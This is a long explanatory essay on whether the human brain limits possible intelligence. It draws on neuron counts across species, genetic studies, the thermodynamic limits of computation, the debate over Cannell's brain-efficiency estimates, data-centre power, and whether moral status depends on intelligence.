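Some trade-offs come from the problems that a mind has to solve. One of these is when to stop working on something and move on. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out when an animal should leave one patch of food for another, and the same reasoning applies to attention. Suppose that t seconds on a task bring a total benefit of 1 − e^(−0.6t), so that each second adds less than the one before, and that switching to the next task takes five seconds. The average benefit per second is

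(1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5)

This is highest, at about 0.104, for someone who switches after 2.9 seconds. It falls to 0.075 for someone who switches after one second and to 0.067 for someone who stays for ten. A drug that lengthened attention would therefore help the person who switches after one second and harm the person who stays for ten. Similarly, Delia Randall and colleagues found in 2005 that the stimulant modafinil improved performance only among participants with lower IQs.

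A machine faces the same trade-off, but its best balance can differ from a human brain's, and it may benefit more. If switching took half a second instead of five, the best time to switch would be after about 1.1 seconds, and the average benefit would nearly triple, to 0.30.

Improving one ability can also harm another. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevsky, whose memory seemed to have no limit. Shereshevsky had trouble recognising faces because he noticed and remembered every change of expression. A person who forgets such details may find it easier to see what stays the same. But one case doesn't establish a general law. A computer can also store every photograph of a face alongside a short description of its permanent features.

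### What inherited differences show

People seem to have many genetic differences that affect their intelligence, which we would not expect if human intelligence were at a hard biological limit. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues compared the genomes of nearly 270,000 people and found 205 regions associated with scores on intelligence tests. Together, the variants they measured predicted only about 5 per cent of the differences in scores, which suggests that thousands of variants each have a tiny effect.

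The physicist Stephen Hsu argued in 2014 that this leaves enormous room for improvement, because everyone has inherited only some of the favourable variants. Suppose there are N variants, a person has an even chance of inheriting the better version of each, and each better version adds the same amount, a. The average total is then Na/2, and the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, is a√N/2. Someone with every better version would be Na/2 above average, which is √N standard deviations. For 10,000 variants, that is 100 standard deviations, or 1,500 IQ points.

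An IQ of 1,600 has no clear meaning, since the scale only ranks people against each other. The calculation assumes that genetic effects that add up among ordinary people would keep adding up far outside the human range. Some genetic variants may help in one combination and harm in another, and some may raise the risk of disease. Others may only appear to raise ability, because the parents who pass them on also provide more books or a quieter home.

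Selective breeding can push a trait far beyond its earlier range. In 2014 Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised chickens from a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed. After eight weeks, the older strain weighed 0.9 kilograms on average and the newer one 4.2. But fast-growing chickens often have leg and heart problems. Intelligence also varies partly through inheritance, which makes it very likely that some people could be born more able than anyone alive today, but doesn't show how much more able they could be or what the side effects would be.

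Environment matters too. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, much too fast for genetic change to be the cause. So even if we fully understood today's inherited differences, we would not know the most that a human brain can do.

### Are humans the least intelligent species that could build a civilisation?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He thinks we hold this position because we got there first. If intelligence increased gradually among our ancestors, the first species intelligent enough to start a civilization would have been only slightly above the necessary level. It would then have built cities and computers long before natural selection could make it much more intelligent.

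The second half of this argument is convincing. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, or fewer than 500 generations, and most of modern technology is less than ten generations old. The first half depends on when people passed the necessary level. Our species is about 300,000 years old, so if its earliest members were already intelligent enough to farm, about 290,000 years passed before anyone did. Perhaps they lacked a stable climate, a large enough population or the right inherited knowledge. In that case, intelligence could have kept increasing past the minimum before farming began. Farming then began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years, which makes more sense if the trigger was a change in climate or culture rather than in intelligence.

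"Least intelligent" is probably too strong, though people may well be near the minimum needed to start a civilisation. Starting one also takes more than intelligence, since a highly intelligent dolphin would still have no hands and could not light a fire. Even if people are near the minimum, that does not show how much higher intelligence can go. Bostrom's suggestion does remove one reason for thinking that people are near the top, which is that no other species has started a civilisation.

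### Birds, octopuses and a chimpanzee

Other animals show which features of the human brain are not necessary for intelligence. Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a soup of cell nuclei. She, Seweryn Olkowicz and other colleagues have used the method on many species. The last column of the table covers the cerebral cortex in mammals and the corresponding region in birds, the pallium.

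| Species | Brain mass in grams | Neurons, in billions | Neurons in cortex or pallium, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,500 | 86 | 16 |
| African elephant | 4,600 | 257 | 5.6 |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 | 6.4 | 1.7 |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Raven | 14 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. A macaw has slightly more neurons in its pallium than a macaque has in its cortex, although the macaque's brain is four times as heavy. The bird's neurons are packed more closely, which shortens the connections between them. In 2022, Kaya von Eugen and colleagues estimated that a pigeon's neurons use about a third as much energy as a typical mammal's.

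A brain as heavy as ours would contain about 220 billion neurons if they were packed as densely as a macaw's. Nobody knows whether a brain could keep that density at such a size, or whether the extra neurons would make it more intelligent. But evolution has produced brain tissue with neurons packed more densely than in ours.

Birds also lack the six-layered cortex of mammals. In *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, Solé and Seoane (2022) date the split between bird and mammal brains to about 340 million years ago, yet find that both groups learn, avoid predators and make decisions in broadly similar ways. The layered cortex may be a good design, but other designs can also support complex thought.

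Octopuses, which are much more distant relatives, have about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in the arms. In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an octopus's arm and its brain, then stimulated the arm. It still extended almost normally, so the arm must contain the program for the movement. The brain can leave such details to the arm, so fewer signals need to pass between them. Octopuses nevertheless solve many of the same problems as other animals, and Solé and Seoane treat them as another case of different brains producing similar behaviour.

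Octopus eyes are similar to ours, with a lens that focuses an image on a layer of light-sensitive cells. In the human eye, the nerve fibres run in front of those cells and leave through a gap in the layer, which creates a blind spot. An octopus has no blind spot because its nerve fibres run behind the cells. Our arrangement works well enough, but it is an accident of evolution that an engineer needn't copy.

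The best-known case of an animal apparently beating people at a mental task is a chimpanzee called Ayumu. Inoue and Matsuzawa, in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), taught six chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the main test, five numerals appeared in random places and were then covered by white squares. The chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. The chance of doing this by guessing was 1 in 120.

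Ayumu's accuracy stayed about the same whether the numerals were visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. At 210 milliseconds, there is almost no time to move the eyes. Nine university students did worse as the time got shorter, and none came close to his score of about 79 per cent at 210 milliseconds. His mother, Ai, scored below the students' average.

But Ayumu had practised for many sessions, and the students had not. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) found that two people matched him after practice. Collins's *Humans 1, Chimps 0* describes a later test in which two trained students surpassed him, and notes how widely the original claim had already spread. Ayumu may still be faster. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* reports that he responded in about 700 milliseconds on a similar task, while adults took 1,000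 to 1,500, but these adults also lacked his practice.

Other evidence suggests that chimpanzees have less working memory than people. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) reviewed many experiments in *On the working memory of humans and great apes* and concluded that a chimpanzee can hold about two items in mind, compared with the traditional estimate of seven for people. They put chimpanzees' working memory at the level of a four- or five-year-old child's. But Christoph Völter, quoted in Seed Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, found that chimpanzees perform like seven-year-olds on a task that needs little training.

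### Do brains and machines arrive at the same solutions?

If animals with very different brains solve problems in similar ways, machines might do so too. Solé and Seoane argue that there may be only a limited number of good designs for a mind. Their simplest example is the threshold unit, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943 as a model of a neuron. The unit multiplies each incoming signal, S, by the strength of its connection, w, and becomes active if

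Σ w × S > θ

where θ is its threshold. With two inputs of strength 1 and a threshold of 1.5, the unit responds only when both inputs are active. With a threshold of 0.5, it responds to either. Networks of such units can carry out any logical operation. The genes in a cell also switch each other on and off in a threshold-like way, although they have nothing to do with nerves.

Artificial networks use threshold-like units because engineers borrowed the idea from neurons, so this resemblance is partly inherited. Wiring provides more independent evidence. Both brains and microchips roughly follow Rent's rule, which says that a group of N elements has

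C = k × N^p

connections to the rest of the system, where k is the average number of connections per element. Solé and Seoane give p as about 0.8 for both. A group ten times as large therefore has only about 6.3 times as many outside connections, so most connections stay local. Chip designers didn't copy this from the brain. They had the same problem of fitting many connections into a small space.

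Experiments also show that limited resources can produce brain-like features. In 2023 Jascha Achterberg and colleagues trained artificial networks whose units had positions in an imaginary three-dimensional space, with a penalty for long connections. The networks developed clusters of units with specialised jobs, somewhat like regions of a brain. Kucherov and colleagues cite similar results from networks with limited capacity or energy. These features may therefore be good ways to save wire and energy, in which case a machine with plenty of both would need them less.

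The evidence from vision is mixed. Solé and Seoane report that networks trained to recognise objects develop units whose activity resembles that of neurons in the human visual system, but the layered design of those networks came partly from research on animal vision. In 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues found that as networks became better at labelling photographs, they matched activity in monkeys' brains more closely at first and then less closely. The later gains in accuracy must have come from changes that made the networks less like a brain.

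Brains and machines also seem to learn differently. Developers usually train networks with backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. To do exactly this, a brain would need return paths that match its forward connections, and neuroscientists have not found them. Solé and Seoane describe simpler schemes that a brain could use to get a similar result. Today's language models also rely on the transformer, which lets a model compare every part of a text with every earlier part. Little of its design comes from known brain circuits, and people could not read this way because their working memory holds only a few items.

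Solé and Seoane accept that engineers can build systems unlike anything in nature, but they expect autonomous minds, which maintain themselves and act in an uncertain world, to resemble evolved ones. They also think such minds will probably need bodies and some form of evolution. In 2022 they judged that machines were still very far from true language abilities. Language models have since become the most versatile machines available, and they have no bodies, which is evidence that at least some kinds of intelligence don't need one.

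### What convergence means for the brain as a template

If good designs converge on the brain's because they solve the same problem, designers should be able to find them without studying a brain, as chip designers did with Rent's rule. Starting from the brain could still save time, but copying it is most useful where it does something well that engineers haven't discovered for themselves, such as learning a great deal from little experience.

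A designer who copies the brain also needs to know why each feature is there. Local wiring saves space in any physical machine, but a computer has no use for a small head at birth or a blind spot. Many features are harder to classify, such as forgetting, which might be a defect of living tissue or might help the brain to generalise, as Shereshevsky's difficulties suggest. A faithful copy of the brain would avoid the risk of leaving out something essential, but it would also reproduce limits that evolved because food was scarce and a baby's head had to fit through the birth canal.

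### The space of possible minds

In a 1984 essay, the philosopher Aaron Sloman proposed that researchers study the structure of the space of possible minds. He argued that systems differ in many separate abilities, such as whether they can form plans or examine their own thoughts, and that adding one of these can abruptly change what a system does. He therefore rejected the idea of a smooth line from simple minds to complex ones. He also rejected the idea of a single boundary between things that have minds and things that don't. On this view, the human mind and the octopus mind are each a region in a large space.

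*Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) proposes several levels of intelligence. The simplest is choosing the best action here and now, given one's goals, memories and senses. The next adds learning throughout life, and the fullest adds abilities such as language, self-awareness and cooperation. Real systems only approximate these levels. A language model, for example, can use language impressively but learn little after its training ends, so it doesn't fit neatly on any one level. Rosenbloom admits that we know very little about possible minds beyond those that already exist.

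Solé and Seoane draw a smaller map with three dimensions: how complex a system's computations are, how autonomous it is, and how much it interacts with others. Humans are high on all three. In 2022, artificial systems were mostly low on autonomy and social interaction, and a large empty region of the map separated them from living things.

An empty region in the space of possible minds could mean that no mind can exist there, or only that nothing has reached it yet. Evolution can reach a design only through a series of ancestors that each survived and reproduced, so it may have missed many designs that would work. Engineers can build a prototype that fails completely, keep one useful part and start again, but they have been doing this with artificial minds for less than a century. Nearly all known minds belong to animals on one planet, and those animals inherited neurons from ancestors that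 lived more than 500 million years ago.

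## How close is the brain to the physical limits of computation?

The laws of physics limit how fast signals can travel in any mind made of matter, whether it evolved or was engineered. They also set a minimum amount of heat that a computer must release when it erases information. If the brain already did as much computing as physics allows with the energy it uses, that would be some evidence for a ceiling on intelligence.

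Rough calculations suggest that the brain uses millions of times more energy than the theoretical minimum. It may still be close to the best possible machine of its size and power made from ordinary components. But engineers can build larger machines, and the largest data centres use tens of millions of times as much power as a brain.

### Brains and computers as machines

The signal speeds and switching rates in this table come from Jacob Cannell's much-debated essay *Brain Efficiency* (2022), and the estimate of the brain's memory comes from Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). The AI chip is Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024. The data centre is Colossus 2, which Epoch AI ranked in September 2026 as the largest AI data centre in operation.

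| | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | Up to about 100 metres a second | At least 150 million metres a second |
| Switching rate | Up to about 1,000 times a second | About a billion times a second |
| Power | About 20 watts | About 1,000 watts for the chip, 946 million for the data centre |
| Memory | At most about 50 terabytes | About 0.18 terabytes on the chip, far more across many chips |
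| Reliability | Single signals often fail, and most lost neurons never grow back | Errors are very rare, and owners can keep backups and replace parts |
| Copying learned skills | Each person has to learn them | A copy takes seconds or minutes |
| Room for expansion | The skull sets the size | Owners can add more chips |

A signal in a computer travels more than a million times as fast as one in the fastest nerve fibres, so a machine can be much larger than a brain without being slower. At 100 metres a second, a nerve signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. *Towards Generalizing the Information Theory for Neural Communication* gives the speed of electronic pulses as about two-thirds of the speed of light. At that speed, a signal could cross a data centre 100 metres wide in half a microsecond, about 1/3,000 of the time a nerve signal takes to cross the brain.

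The switching rates of neurons and transistors are harder to compare because a neuron may combine thousands of incoming signals before it fires, whereas a transistor only turns on or off. A chip therefore needs many switches to do what a neuron does each time it fires.

Neurons may also be more reliable than the table suggests. Zheng and Meister report that a single fibre in the optic nerve can signal what it has detected to within a millisecond, and that a single neuron in a monkey's brain can distinguish two images as precisely as the monkey itself can. But few neurons have backups, so a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave someone blind in the part of the visual field that the lost neurons covered.

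Zheng and Meister estimate the brain's memory capacity by assuming that memories are stored in the strengths of about 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. At about 5 bits per synapse, the capacity is roughly 50 terabytes, more than the combined memory of 250 B200 chips. They think people store far less. Someone who memorised 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes, and the genome could add at most 0.8 gigabytes. This lower estimate is only as reliable as the assumed rate of 10 bits a second.

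People have no quick way to copy what they know. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) points out that two brains share no memory, so information can pass between them only through one person's actions and the other's senses. Speech carries about 39 bits a second across 17 languages. At that rate, passing on 4 gigabytes would take 26 years of non-stop talking, while a network connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about three seconds. Every copy of a trained AI model has the same skills, and any mistakes the model learned.

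### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister estimate that people can act on 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so 10 bits are enough to pick one possibility out of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. In an interview with The Transmitter, Meister gives the example of a typist, who in the next second could type any one of about 1,000 different strings of letters.

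An advanced typist manages about 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so with five characters to a word the rate is

2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second

Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to type random letters.

People's fingers don't seem to be what limits them. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube, cover their eyes and then solve it. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 12 a second, without having to move much. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached about 18 bits a second. Other activities on Zheng and Meister's list range from 5 bits a second for simple choices to 30–50 for recognising objects, so 10 is a typical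 value, not a strict limit.

The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, but people act on only about one in every 100 million bits that reach their senses. Zheng and Meister say that nobody can explain this ratio, or why a brain with so many neurons can follow only one train of thought at a time. A chess grandmaster, for example, considers possible moves one after another, although considering them all at once would be a great advantage.

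The main published objection is that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement, such as the constant small adjustments someone makes when crossing a stream on wet stones. According to Xie and Alanwar, the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the limit doesn't apply to this kind of control, which they think occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system. Sauerbrei doesn't dispute the rest of the estimate, and Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) quotes him as calling the findings on conscious tasks "airtight". If he is right about movement, the estimate omits what Moravec's paradox suggests brains do best.

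The figure also depends on which differences in behaviour matter. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a key slightly harder adds nothing to a typist's rate, because it doesn't change the text. It would add to a pianist's rate, because it changes the music. A person can also think a lot while producing few bits. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among 30 moves produces about 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second.

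Still, slow output is a disadvantage in conversation. At five bits per word, the same figure used for the typist, Hackenburg and colleagues' AI produced at least 1,470 bits a second, while the debaters produced about 3. This difference helps explain why the AI was more persuasive.

The estimate also counts against Deutsch's hope that people could keep up with machines by connecting their brains to faster hardware. Elon Musk has said his company Neuralink aims to give people a faster connection to computers than their fingers provide. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through Neuralink at about 10 bits a second, a rate they say a telephone can already handle. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador agrees in Scientific American that neural engineering may be unable to overcome this limit, though he doesn't know why it exists.

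### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has an unavoidable energy cost. Before a computer erases a bit, the bit could be 0 or 1. Afterwards it is always 0, so there are fewer possible states and its entropy, or disorder, has fallen. Total entropy can't fall, so the computer has to release heat that raises the entropy of its surroundings. The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy. The least heat that a computer can release in erasing one bit is

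k × T × ln 2

where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Body temperature is about 310 kelvins, so in the brain this Landauer limit is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested Landauer's principle by using a laser to trap a tiny glass bead in one of two positions, which represented 0 and 1. As they erased the bit more slowly, the heat released approached the minimum the principle allows. A colder computer has a lower limit, but on a warm planet cooling it would use at least as much energy as the computer saved.

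*Does a label survive the loop?* (2026) calculates that a 20-watt brain could rewrite at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bits a second. How close the brain comes to that limit depends on how much computing it does. Joseph Carlsmith (2020) investigated a related question in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He estimated how many arithmetic operations a second a computer would need to perform tasks as well as a person, given the right software. His main method multiplies the number of signals that cross synapses each second, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵, by the 1 to 100 operations that it might take to model each one, which gives a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹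 at under 10 per cent.

If the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, each one uses

20 / 10¹⁵ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules

which is about 7 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. The result depends heavily on Carlsmith's estimate.

| Operations a second | Joules per operation | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 670 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 million |
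| 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 67,000 |
| 10²¹ | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 7 |

The calculation also assumes that one operation erases one bit, but multiplying two numbers can erase many. More fundamentally, *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) notes that Carlsmith estimated how much computing it would take to imitate the brain's mechanisms, not how much the brain does. A computer might need a thousand operations to imitate a single step in a synapse. If we counted only the 10 bits a second that appear in behaviour, the brain would be using 2 joules per bit, or nearly 10²¹ times the limit.

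Despite these problems, the experts Carlsmith consulted about the physics expected the brain to use far more energy than the physical minimum. Riedel points out that most of what happens in the brain, such as maintaining cells, produces heat but computes nothing. David Wolpert says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020) that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along a fibre. He accepts the calculation as a first approximation but thinks a rigorous version would need a large research project. Some biological processes are much more efficient. Wolpert found that ribosomes, which assemble proteins in cells, use only about 100 times the minimum energy for the computation involved.

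Computer chips are probably further from the limit than the brain is. In 2020 Wolpert estimated that silicon computers use 10 million to 100 million times the minimum energy. By Nvidia's specifications, the B200 performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers using 1,000 watts, which is about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or 150 million times the limit for one bit. On Carlsmith's central estimate of the computation needed to match a brain, the brain is about 22 times as efficient as the chip. But the two are equally efficient if matching a brain takes only 4.5 × 10¹³ operations a second, which is within his range.

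Engineers are also still improving chips. With less precise 8-bit numbers, the B200 can do twice as many operations for the same energy. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that leading AI chips were becoming about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, they would close a 22-fold gap in about nine years.

### How much better could a machine do?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, has claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than physics allows. If so, machines could compute far more than the brain without using more energy. Cannell thinks this estimate is wrong because no working computer could run at the Landauer limit. He argues that the brain is already within about a factor of ten of the best possible efficiency for a computer of its size.

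Part of his argument concerns reliability. Heat makes particles move at random, which can flip a switch by accident. If E is the energy that holds the switch in place, the chance of an error is roughly

e^(−E/kT)

When E equals the Landauer limit, the chance of an error is one half, so the switch is no better than a coin toss. The chance falls to about 1 in 1,000 at ten times the limit and about 1 in 10¹⁵ at 50 times. A computer that makes billions of switches a second needs an error rate closer to 1 in 10¹⁵.

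Synapses also do more than switch on and off. In Cannell's account, a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection and represents the result by the number of charged particles that move. That number varies at random by about its square root, so a synapse needs about 256², or 65,000, particles to distinguish 256 levels (8 bits of precision). Cannell estimates that one such multiplication takes about 10⁻¹⁵ joules, more than 300,000 times the Landauer limit. If he is right, this reduces the unexplained gap from a factor of 7 million to about 20.

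Finally, the brain has to move signals. It consists mostly of wiring, and signals lose energy as they travel along ordinary wires. Cannell estimates that the brain would need about a watt for this even if its wires were as efficient as possible. A smaller brain would need less wiring, and he thinks the brain could be at least ten times smaller in each direction. But the same heat would have to escape through a hundredth of the surface, so the smaller brain would be much harder to cool.

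*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a reply by DaemonicSigil, accepts that these may be serious engineering problems but argues that they are not physical limits. A switch can use a lot of energy to hold a bit and recover most of that energy afterwards, as an electric car does when it brakes. Only the Landauer minimum has to be lost. A computer also doesn't have to use thousands of charged particles to multiply. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally could in principle use about 20,000 times less energy than Cannell's figure.

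Moving information also requires no minimum amount of energy. The reply gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which can carry its data any distance without using energy. Light and superconductors can carry signals with very little loss. Cannell dismisses both as impractical inside a chip, because light needs components that are too large and superconductors need extreme cold. DaemonicSigil answers that this is a prediction about what inventors will manage to do. Unlike a thermodynamic limit, an engineering problem rules out a better machine only until somebody solves it.

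In the comments on the reply, Cannell says he was writing only about conventional computers, which throw away the energy that holds a bit whenever they erase it. Brains and today's chips both work this way. He concedes he should have said "limits for conventional computation" and that more exotic machines could eventually be more efficient.

The most discussed alternative is reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits by keeping enough information to undo every step. Riedel says that a simple method can convert any program into this form, and that for large computations the result need only be two or three times as slow. Wolpert doubts that reversible computing would help, because reusing the computer requires erasing everything it has stored. Riedel replies to this kind of objection that a long computation produces far more intermediate results than final ones. A reversible computer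 could undo the intermediate steps and would have to erase only its inputs and answers. Cannell objects that errors would build up in such a machine, and that correcting them also takes energy. Nobody has yet built a practical reversible computer, so it is too early to say who is right.

Even for conventional computers, Cannell's estimate is uncertain. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's contest to get the essay checked, objects that synapses look extremely wasteful, because each signal uses about 10,000 transmitter molecules and the cell also has to pump thousands of ions back across its membrane. Cannell replies that synapses need many particles to be precise, but the number depends on how precise they are. Zheng and Meister use about 5 bits, or 32 levels. By the same reasoning, that would take only about 1,000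 particles and 64 times less energy than the 8 bits Cannell assumes for the more precise synapses. He knows of measurements similar to theirs, but chooses 8 bits because artificial networks seem to need between 5 and 8 bits to learn well.

*My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) also disputes Cannell's figures for wiring. So the brain is plausibly an efficient machine of its kind, since engineers have not yet built a better one that runs on 20 watts, but the factor of ten is much less certain.

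### Efficiency and total capacity

A machine can use energy less efficiently than a brain and still do much more computing, just as a racing car uses far more energy per kilometre than a cyclist but still wins the race. The brain is limited to about 20 watts because our ancestors had to find the food to power it. Epoch AI puts the power of the Colossus 2 data centre at about 946 megawatts, enough for about 47 million brains.

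Chips use more energy per operation, so the data centre can't do as much computing as 47 million brains. Suppose a B200 needs about 2,000 watts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. A data centre of this size could then run about 470,000 chips, which would perform about 10²¹ operations a second. On Carlsmith's central estimate, this would match about a million brains, though his range allows anything from 10,000 to 100 million.

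Memory may be a tighter limit. Carlsmith warns that a computer also has to store information and move it quickly enough. Cannell calculated that a 2021 chip was fast enough to simulate a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory. If storing the strengths of all the synapses in a brain takes 50 terabytes, the 470,000 chips could hold them for only about 1,700 brains, though that is still far more than one skull holds.

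Electricity is cheap enough that efficiency may not matter much. Another commenter on the *$250 prize* post imagines a machine that matches a person but uses 20 kilowatts, 1,000 times as much power as a brain. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost 3 dollars an hour to run, less than half the American federal minimum wage. Cannell answers that the world produces less than 5 terawatts of electricity, all of which would power fewer than 250 million such machines. He adds that efficiency matters greatly for robots, which have to carry their own power supply. These constraints limit how many such machines people could run, and where, but not how intelligent each one could be.

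Efficient hardware also doesn't guarantee efficient thinking. A person's brain uses about 1,200 joules in the minute it might take to multiply two four-digit numbers on paper, while a chip uses less than a trillionth of a joule for the arithmetic itself. The brain's neurons may be close to the best that anyone could build from such materials, but they are badly organised for arithmetic. Other kinds of thinking may leave similar room for improvement. Cannell believes the brain's learning methods are reasonably efficient too, but he admits his argument is "softer and less quantitative" than his argument about energy.

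More power can also make a machine faster. Cannell estimates that a machine built like a brain would need about 10 megawatts to run a million times as fast, about 1 per cent of what Colossus 2 uses. At the size of a skull, it would be hotter than the surface of the Sun. Engineers would have to spread it out, which would slow it somewhat because signals would have further to travel. But it would still be much faster than a brain, since a signal can cross a whole data centre about 3,000 times as fast as it can cross a brain.

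More computing doesn't always produce more intelligence, however. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, the largest data centres already do enough computing to match about a million people, yet in recent tests general AI systems failed most long office tasks. They probably need better software or training, and nobody knows how much intelligence extra hardware would add once they had it. The brain's limited power supply is a reason to expect that larger machines could do more, but we can't infer from it how much more.

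Cannell doesn't regard the brain as a ceiling. When a commenter read him as saying that AI could never greatly surpass people because they are already near the limit, he replied, "I certainly don't believe that". He was arguing about how fast AI could improve. If a machine that equals the brain already uses energy almost as efficiently as conventional hardware can, it can't become a million times more capable overnight by redesigning itself. It would need more chips and power stations, which would take people years to build. That would slow Good's intelligence explosion but wouldn't stop it at the human level.

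## Does human worth depend on being the most intelligent?

If machines can surpass the human brain, some people will conclude that humans matter less than they thought. Many have explained our importance by our intelligence, which no other animal matches. Their worry amounts to this argument:

1. People matter more than other animals.
2. They matter more because they are more intelligent.
3. If greater intelligence makes people matter more than animals, it would make a much more intelligent being matter more than people.
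4. A much more intelligent being would therefore matter more than people.

In this argument, a being matters if it has moral status, meaning that its interests count morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, but a parked car can't be wronged, so scratching it wrongs only its owner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes full moral status, the highest that most people recognise, as a very strong presumption against killing a being or experimenting on it, even to benefit others. Some philosophers add strong reasons to help such a being and to treat it fairly.

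Moral status is different from usefulness. During an epidemic, a hospital might vaccinate nurses first because they will save others, without believing their lives are worth more. Moral status is also different from pride in one's abilities. When Lee Sedol retired in 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo, he said that even if he became number one there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". He had lost a reason to play Go, but harming him would have been just as wrong as before.

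The claim that people matter more than animals is ambiguous too. Most of us would save a person from a fire before a rabbit, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that could be because the person has more to lose by dying, not because she has higher status.

### Intelligence and human equality

In 1809 Thomas Jefferson wrote that although Isaac Newton surpassed others in understanding, he was "not therefore lord of the person or property of others". Jefferson violated this principle by enslaving more than 600 people over his lifetime, but it is now widely accepted. Murdering a brilliant mathematician is no worse than murdering someone who failed every mathematics exam, although it would be if moral status rose steadily with intelligence.

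Someone who bases moral status on intelligence can argue that equal status requires only a certain minimum of it. The philosopher John Rawls compared this kind of equality to being inside a circle, where a point near the edge is just as much inside as the centre. This explains why Newton had no more rights than his neighbours. It also weakens the worry that a superintelligent machine would rank above people, because it would have the same status as everyone else who meets the minimum.

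But a minimum could exclude some human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* discusses people with "radical" cognitive disabilities, which prevent them from being aware of themselves over time, acting on reasons or responding to moral demands. People with mild or moderate disabilities can do these things. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is this disabled. Eva Kittay sees no reason to assume so, while Jeff McMahan thinks it very likely, because a baby's brain could stop developing before these abilities appear. Any particular person's abilities are hard to judge, since someone who cannot speak may understand more than tests reveal.

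*Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (McMahan, 2009) describes a conflict in ordinary beliefs. Most people think it would be permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save an adult human. Nobody suggests killing a human with a less capable mind than the chimpanzee, even to save several people. If intelligence were what protected people, both killings should be permissible or neither should.

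Some philosophers propose treating everyone as if they met the minimum level of intelligence for moral status. One argument is that allowing experiments on people who didn't meet it might make us crueller to each other. That is a reason to protect them, but it is about the effects on the rest of us, whereas moral status is about what we owe to a being for its own sake.

Some people are more certain that all human beings are equal than of any argument to the contrary, so they reject the claim that worth depends on intelligence. McMahan replies that even firm convictions need examination when they conflict with other convictions. He is right, because many slaveholders were just as sure of theirs. But people can resolve this conflict by treating animals better instead of treating disabled people worse. McMahan argues that those who campaign for the rights of people with severe cognitive disabilities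 should, for consistency, be willing to become vegetarian.

### What else could moral status depend on?

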